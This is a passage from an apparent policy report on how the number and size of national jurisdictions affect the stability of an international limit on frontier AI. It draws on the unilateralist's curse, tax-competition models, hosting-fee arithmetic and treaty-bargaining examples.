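The nuclear record is the most reassuring for anyone who fears that one defection must end all restraint, since most states went without nuclear weapons for decades even though others had gained a lot from them. But the hazards then were mostly separate, and no newcomer could disarm the existing powers. In the two weakest-link cases, the private gain was small or doubtful. None of the four cases combined a large private gain with a common hazard, which is what people fear in a race to superintelligence.

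## How the number and size of jurisdictions change the incentive to defect

Nearly 200 governments could, in principle, permit what a treaty on frontier AI forbids. That number changes when countries break up, as the Soviet Union did in 1991, or pool some of their powers, as members of the European Union have. Fragmentation, meaning more independent jurisdictions, usually smaller on average, can make a limit harder to keep for several separate reasons. With more governments, there are more chances that one of them defects, a treaty has more members to satisfy, and more places may be able to host a dangerous project. A smaller country also has less to lose in total from a disaster.

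### More states, more chances

As an illustration, suppose each state independently has a 1 per cent chance of defecting. With n states, the chance that none defects is 0.99ⁿ.

| Number of states | Chance that none defects | Average share that defects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 1% |
| 10 | 90% | 1% |
| 100 | 37% | 1% |
| 200 | 13% | 1% |

Fragmentation makes no difference if restraint is a summation good, because on average 99 per cent of the restraint remains however many states provide it (last column). If restraint is a weakest-link good, the relevant figure is the chance of full restraint (middle column). To keep that chance at 90 per cent, each of 200 states would have to be about one-twentieth as likely to defect as each of ten.

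Real governments don't decide independently. Many small states follow a powerful ally, so 200 states might behave more like ten or twenty. If each state had a 1 per cent chance of defecting and all states always acted together, the chance that none defects would be 99 per cent for any number of states, but in the other 1 per cent of cases they would all defect.

The calculation also takes the 1 per cent chance of defecting as given, but that chance depends on what a state believes about the danger and what it would gain by defecting. The state's size can affect that gain.

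### The most optimistic judge decides for everyone

States can defect by honest mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each member could carry out some project alone and all of them care only about the common good. Each member estimates the project's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the project is in fact harmful and each member has a chance p of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that somebody goes ahead is

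1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

where N is the number of members. The average estimate may be quite accurate, but the highest one decides what happens, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. This is the unilateralist's curse, and the optimist among the ten states was an example of it.

The next table shows the chance that somebody goes ahead (own calculation), based on how the project's true harm compares with the typical error (one standard deviation). The calculation assumes, as the paper does, that errors follow a normal distribution.

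| Number of states | Harm equals the typical error | Harm is twice the error | Harm is three times the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1.3% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 99% | 24% |

Halving the typical error moves the group from the first column to the second. For ten states, that cuts the risk from 82 to 21 per cent, whereas reducing the number of states from ten to four with the error unchanged cuts it only to 50 per cent. Experts disagree so widely about the danger of frontier AI that the first column may be the most realistic. Better evidence could therefore do more to protect a limit than having fewer governments, provided that the governments don't all rely on the same flawed evidence.

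Leaving the decision to national law doesn't solve the problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the nation with the highest opinion of a project is the most likely to allow it, which is one way a permissive jurisdiction can arise. The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one party can block an action. A treaty that needs every signatory's ratification depends on the government that thinks worst of it. Fragmentation can therefore make a harmful project more likely to go ahead and a useful treaty more likely to fail.

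A rational optimist would take the curse into account. Its decision makes a difference only if everyone else has decided against the project, and their refusal is evidence that the optimist is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a lone agent should act on any positive estimate, but each of two agents should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 times the typical error, and each of four only if its estimate exceeds the typical error itself. Suppose the optimist among the ten states gave its own estimate of 1 per cent the same weight as each of the other nine states' estimates of 5 per cent (own illustration). Its revised estimate would be 4.6 per cent, so it would expect to lose 4.6 and gain 2 by breaking the limit, and would keep to the limit after all.

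The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse does not affect every kind of agent. But governments are not especially good at treating their rivals' caution as evidence, and may suspect a trick.

Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, puts more weight on a concession in the original paper, that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have kept quiet if he had deferred to the others with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too hostile to dissent for other reasons. A record of survivable mistakes is also weak evidence about a project that might destroy everyone. But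 if frontier AI is safer than most governments believe, having more jurisdictions helps, because at least one will probably go ahead and show the rest that they were wrong.

### Why small countries undercut large ones

Two states that agree completely about the danger may still choose differently because one is much smaller. The best-developed theory of this concerns taxes. *Jeux Sans Frontieres* (Kanbur and Keen, 1993) models two countries of unequal size that compete over taxes. According to *Sensitivity versus size* (Agrawal, Bagh and Mardan, 2025), residents in this model can shop across the border, and the more populous country always sets the higher tax.

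Suppose that one country has 10 million people, its neighbour has 1 million, and everyone buys one item (this report's own illustration of the model). Crossing the border costs nothing for people who live beside it, and the cost rises evenly with distance to $10 for those who live furthest away. If each country sets the tax that brings it the most revenue, the large one charges $7 and the small one $4. The 3 million people in the large country who live nearest the border then shop abroad.

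The small country raises $16 million, or $16 per resident, and the large one raises $49 million, or $4.90 per resident. A low rate loses the small country little revenue from its own residents, since it has few of them, and attracts three times as many shoppers from next door. The large country could win some of those shoppers back only by charging less to the 7 million who shop at home anyway. Two countries of equal size would both charge $10.

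Kanbur and Keen find that the smaller country loses if both countries adopt the same tax rate, set anywhere between the rates they would choose separately, but that both gain if they agree on a minimum rate in that range. In the example, a common rate of $5.50 would raise only $5.5 million for the small country. A minimum of $5 would raise $17.5 million for it and about $56 million for the large country, which could then charge $7.50.

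A small state that earns money by hosting AI developers might resist identical rules everywhere but accept a minimum standard that leaves it some advantage. Unlike a minimum tax, though, a minimum safety standard that is too low could endanger everyone.

The rule that small countries undercut large ones has many exceptions. Agrawal and colleagues show that it can fail once there are more than two jurisdictions and people are unevenly spread. Massachusetts is larger than Connecticut and Rhode Island, but many people live near its borders with both, so it can gain more customers from a tax cut than either of them can. The American county with the highest tax in its neighbourhood is also the most populous in only 16 per cent of cases. How easily business can move seems to matter at least as much as size. A small state with little electricity and no fast data connections won't attract AI developers,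 however lax its laws are.

### A hosting fee shared among few people

Suppose an AI developer offers $10 billion to any state that will host a project the others forbid (own illustration). The project endangers everyone in the world equally, with an expected loss of $5,000 per person.

| Population of host | Fee per head | Expected loss per head | Does hosting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 330 million | $30 | $5,000 | No |
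| 2 million | $5,000 | $5,000 | Indifferent |
| 500,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 | Yes |

A state accepts when the fee for hosting, g, exceeds its own expected loss, p·L. The fee is $10 billion for every host, but L counts only the loss to that state and is smaller for states with fewer people. The smallest state therefore accepts even if it holds the same beliefs as the largest. The expected loss to all eight billion people would be $40 trillion, 4,000 times the fee.

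Dozens of countries have fewer than 2 million people, and the developer needs only one of them. If several compete, they may bid the fee down. A state of 500,000 people gains from any fee above $2.5 billion, so fragmentation could also make it cheaper to find a permissive jurisdiction.

This result depends on the fee being the same for hosts of any size. If the gain from AI is instead proportional to population, perhaps because it comes from growth in the host's own economy, splitting a country doesn't change the decision, because gain and loss shrink in proportion. Every state refuses if the gain is $1,000 per resident and accepts if it is $6,000.

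Real gains are probably a mixture. The gains from productivity growth rise with the size of the economy, while rent from a data centre that serves foreign customers is more like the fixed fee. A decisive military advantage, if superintelligence brought one, might also be worth about as much to a tiny state as to a large one. But a tiny state would find it much harder to keep control of such a system, because larger powers could seize it.

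### Splitting a member of the treaty

Size also affects bargaining. In the three-state treaty, States 1, 2 and 6 agree on a safety level of 3 and get a combined payoff of 13.5. Their payoffs from leaving add up to only 10.375, so transfers can keep all three in the treaty.

If one state is split into equal halves, each with half of its benefits and costs, each half still has the same stand-alone level as the whole (own illustration). The best level for everyone together is also still 3.

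Splitting State 1 leaves the treaty as stable as before. A half that leaves holds everyone to a level of 1, just as the whole state would, and gets 0.25, half of the 0.5 that the whole state would get by leaving. If State 2 splits, a half that leaves holds the level at 2 and gets 1, again half of what the whole state would get.

Splitting State 6 is different because State 6 pays the others. Each half of State 6 gets 3Q − Q²/4 at safety level Q. If one half leaves, the remaining members gain 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 per unit of Q and have combined costs of 2.5 × Q²/2, so they choose Q = 6/2.5 = 2.4. The half that left then gets 7.2 − 1.44 = 5.76.

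| | Payoff from leaving, State 6 whole | Payoff from leaving, State 6 split |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| State 2 | 2 | 2 |
| State 6, or its two halves | 7.875 | 5.76 + 5.76 = 11.52 |
| Total | 10.375 | 14.02 |
| Surplus out of 13.5 | 3.125 | −0.52 |

Before State 6 split in half, its departure would have cut the level from 3 to 1.5, and it would have paid up to 5.625 to prevent that. Now each half would like the other to pay. If one half leaves, the other keeps paying and the level falls only to 2.4, so each half will pay at most 0.99. Together they offer 1.98, but States 1 and 2 need 2.5, so the full treaty fails.

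The damage is smaller than that suggests, because a treaty with one half outside is still stable. The table compares the best stable treaty in each case, which we calculated using the same rule for transfers.

| State 6 is | Members of the best stable treaty | Safety level | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | All three states | 3 | 13.5 |
| Two halves | States 1 and 2 and one half | 2.4 | 12.96 |
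| Six equal parts | State 1 and one part | 1.71 | 11.02 |
| No treaty | None | 1 | 7.5 |

Splitting the payer in two reduces what the treaty achieves by about a tenth, and splitting it in six reduces it by about two fifths. Caparrós and Finus prove more generally that, among members who want a higher level than the treaty sets, one member with a very strong interest is better for stability than several with moderate interests.

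The transfer rule may understate the harm of splitting State 1. It assumes that members divide the surplus without dispute once each has been paid enough to stay. If each half could ruin the treaty, both might hold out for most of the surplus, and negotiations could collapse even though a deal was possible.

### How many states can build it

A state that can't host frontier development can't by itself break a limit on it, so most of the 200 states hardly matter for now. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, expects only two great powers, the United States and China, to develop advanced AI. Roussel and colleagues also count only two for now. Neither source offers a careful census, and two may be slightly too low, since developers in South Korea and Israel fairly quickly built models as large as GPT-3. The Netherlands and Taiwan make machines and chips that nearly every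 frontier project needs, which gives them power over frontier developers but not the ability to build frontier AI themselves.

If only two states matter, a deal between Washington and Beijing would solve most of the problem. If each state had a 1 per cent chance of defecting, the chance that none would defect is 98 per cent with two states and 13 per cent with 200. The two could also use their control over chips to keep others from joining the race.

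A small number of players is reassuring only if each is fairly reliable, but the few states that can build frontier AI also have the most to gain from it. If two such states each had a 20 per cent chance of defecting, the chance that neither would defect would be only 64 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for ten states with a 1 per cent chance each (own illustration).

Writers disagree about what middle powers (influential countries that are not superpowers, such as France or Japan) can do. Leicht describes a paper by the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI in which middle powers would jointly threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure unless the United States changed course. Leicht considers this unworkable, partly because any country in the pact would gain a great deal by defecting from it.

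Leicht also doubts that middle powers can steer development through regulation. The EU's AI Act works by setting conditions for selling in a large market, and a company that finds a condition too burdensome can ask the US government for help. This supports the view that a limit depends more on the two superpowers than on anyone else.

Leicht still sees reasons for the superpowers to pay attention to other countries. Countries with important positions in the chip supply chain have leverage. Using it would ruin their economies, but a government that felt sufficiently threatened by AI might do so anyway. Uneven access to AI could also start regional conflicts that disrupt supply chains or the peace between the United States and China. Either could undermine the conditions a bilateral deal depends on, even if no middle power builds AI of its own.

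The number of capable states can also rise. Leicht complains that AI safety advocates have hesitated to support European frontier models for fear of adding another party to the race. By the earlier arithmetic, a third state with a 1 per cent chance of defecting lowers the chance of full restraint only from 98 to 97 per cent, so the effect of adding Europe depends largely on how likely it is to defect. Falling costs are a greater worry. If the cost of a given capability fell a hundredfold in five years, a ten-year deal between two governments might need dozens of new members before it expired.

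People outside government could also defect. Bostrom and colleagues recall that in the late 1970s perhaps four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it. They could not have built a bomb, but somebody who published a model's weights would be distributing the finished system.

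### When smaller states are easier to restrain

The hosting fee tempts small states, but outsiders can also deter them at lower cost than large ones. Suppose the state of 500,000 has a national income of $25 billion (own illustration). Hosting earns it $10 billion and carries an expected loss of $2.5 billion, so an expected penalty above $7.5 billion, or 30 per cent of its income, would deter it. If imposing that penalty also cost the other states $7.5 billion, and their combined income was $50 trillion, they would lose 0.015 per cent of their income.

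A penalty of 30 per cent of income on a country of 330 million with the same income per head would be about $5 trillion. If imposing it cost the other countries as much, they would lose a tenth of their own income, and few governments would believe such a threat. The other countries could instead pay the small state more than $7.5 billion a year to refuse the developer, but other small states might then ask for the same.

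A patron can take away this advantage, as Russia did when it shielded North Korea from the UN's sanctions monitors. Pressure also has to work on every possible host. If one government expels a developer, the developer can look for another host. It can't easily move a large data centre, but it can quickly copy a model's weights abroad.

Fragmentation can help more directly if it leaves each new state too small to fund a frontier project. Suppose a project costs $200 billion and governments will spend at most 1 per cent of national income on it. A country with an income of $30 trillion could afford it, but if that country split into two with $15 trillion each, neither could afford it alone.

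When a country breaks up, its successors divide its money, but each can keep all of its knowledge, and several may inherit its existing weapons. The break-up of the Soviet Union left nuclear warheads in four new states. Pressure, money and security promises persuaded the three smaller ones to give theirs up, but Russia's later invasions of Ukraine may make other countries less willing to accept such promises. If a country with frontier models broke up, each successor could keep a complete copy of the weights, and nobody could confirm that any of them had deleted its copy.

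### What blocs can change

A bloc reverses fragmentation by making one decision for many countries. If the EU's 27 members each had an independent 1 per cent chance of defecting, the chance that none did would be 76 per cent. If they acted as one state with the same 1 per cent chance, it would be 99 per cent. Among 200 such states, however, treating those 27 as one raises the chance that none defects only from 13 to 17 per cent (own illustration). A bloc makes more difference if its members are a large share of the states that can build dangerous systems.

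Blocs can also correct mistakes by combining several estimates of the danger, though how well they do this depends on their voting rules. The table covers five states considering a project whose harm equals their typical error in estimating it (own calculation).

| How the five states decide | Chance that the harmful project goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself | 58% |
| By majority vote | 3% |
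| Every state must approve the project | 0.01% |
| Every state must approve a ban | 58% |

Bostrom and colleagues favour majority votes in many such cases, though they note that a vote among those able to act leaves out others who would bear the consequences. A bloc that needs unanimity to forbid something is no better at stopping a defector than separate states are. The EU can pass ordinary market rules by a qualified majority, but it needs unanimity on taxes and most foreign policy.

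Joining a union doesn't remove a country's incentive to accept a hosting fee unless the members share the money. A country of 500,000 people in a union of 450 million would get $20,000 per person if it kept a $10 billion fee, but about $22 per person if the fee went to the common budget (own illustration).

Research on taxes gives mixed evidence on blocs that leave some countries out. In *Limits to Competition*, Agrawal (2024) finds that total revenue is higher when some jurisdictions set a common rate than under a minimum rate or full harmonisation. However, his comparison restricts those two policies to rates between the ones that countries would choose separately, while the bloc can set a higher rate. He also finds that, without side-payments, jurisdictions of unequal size form such a bloc only if they are fairly similar, so a small permissive state would be unlikely to join.

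Other economists are less hopeful about tax coordination among a subgroup of countries. Eichner and Pethig find that a self-enforcing tax coalition is small and achieves less as the number of countries grows. In *Enhanced Cooperation in an asymmetric model of Tax Competition*, Vrijburg and de Mooij (2009) use a three-country model and find that closer cooperation by a subgroup is unlikely to be feasible for small countries and may hamper agreement among all countries. Sørensen calculates that if capital moves easily out of a regional bloc, coordination within the bloc brings it only a small fraction of what worldwide coordination would.

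A frontier AI developer that can move its staff, weights and rented computing power to another country is the equivalent of mobile capital. A bloc that restrains only its own territory might drive the most dangerous projects to the least careful host. If the bloc also controls the chips, it can stop the chips from following the developer abroad. Concerned countries that can't do this could still pool their money to pay other countries to comply. In the three-state example, the two halves of State 6 would restore the full treaty if they merged their budgets for transfers, even if they otherwise remained separate countries.
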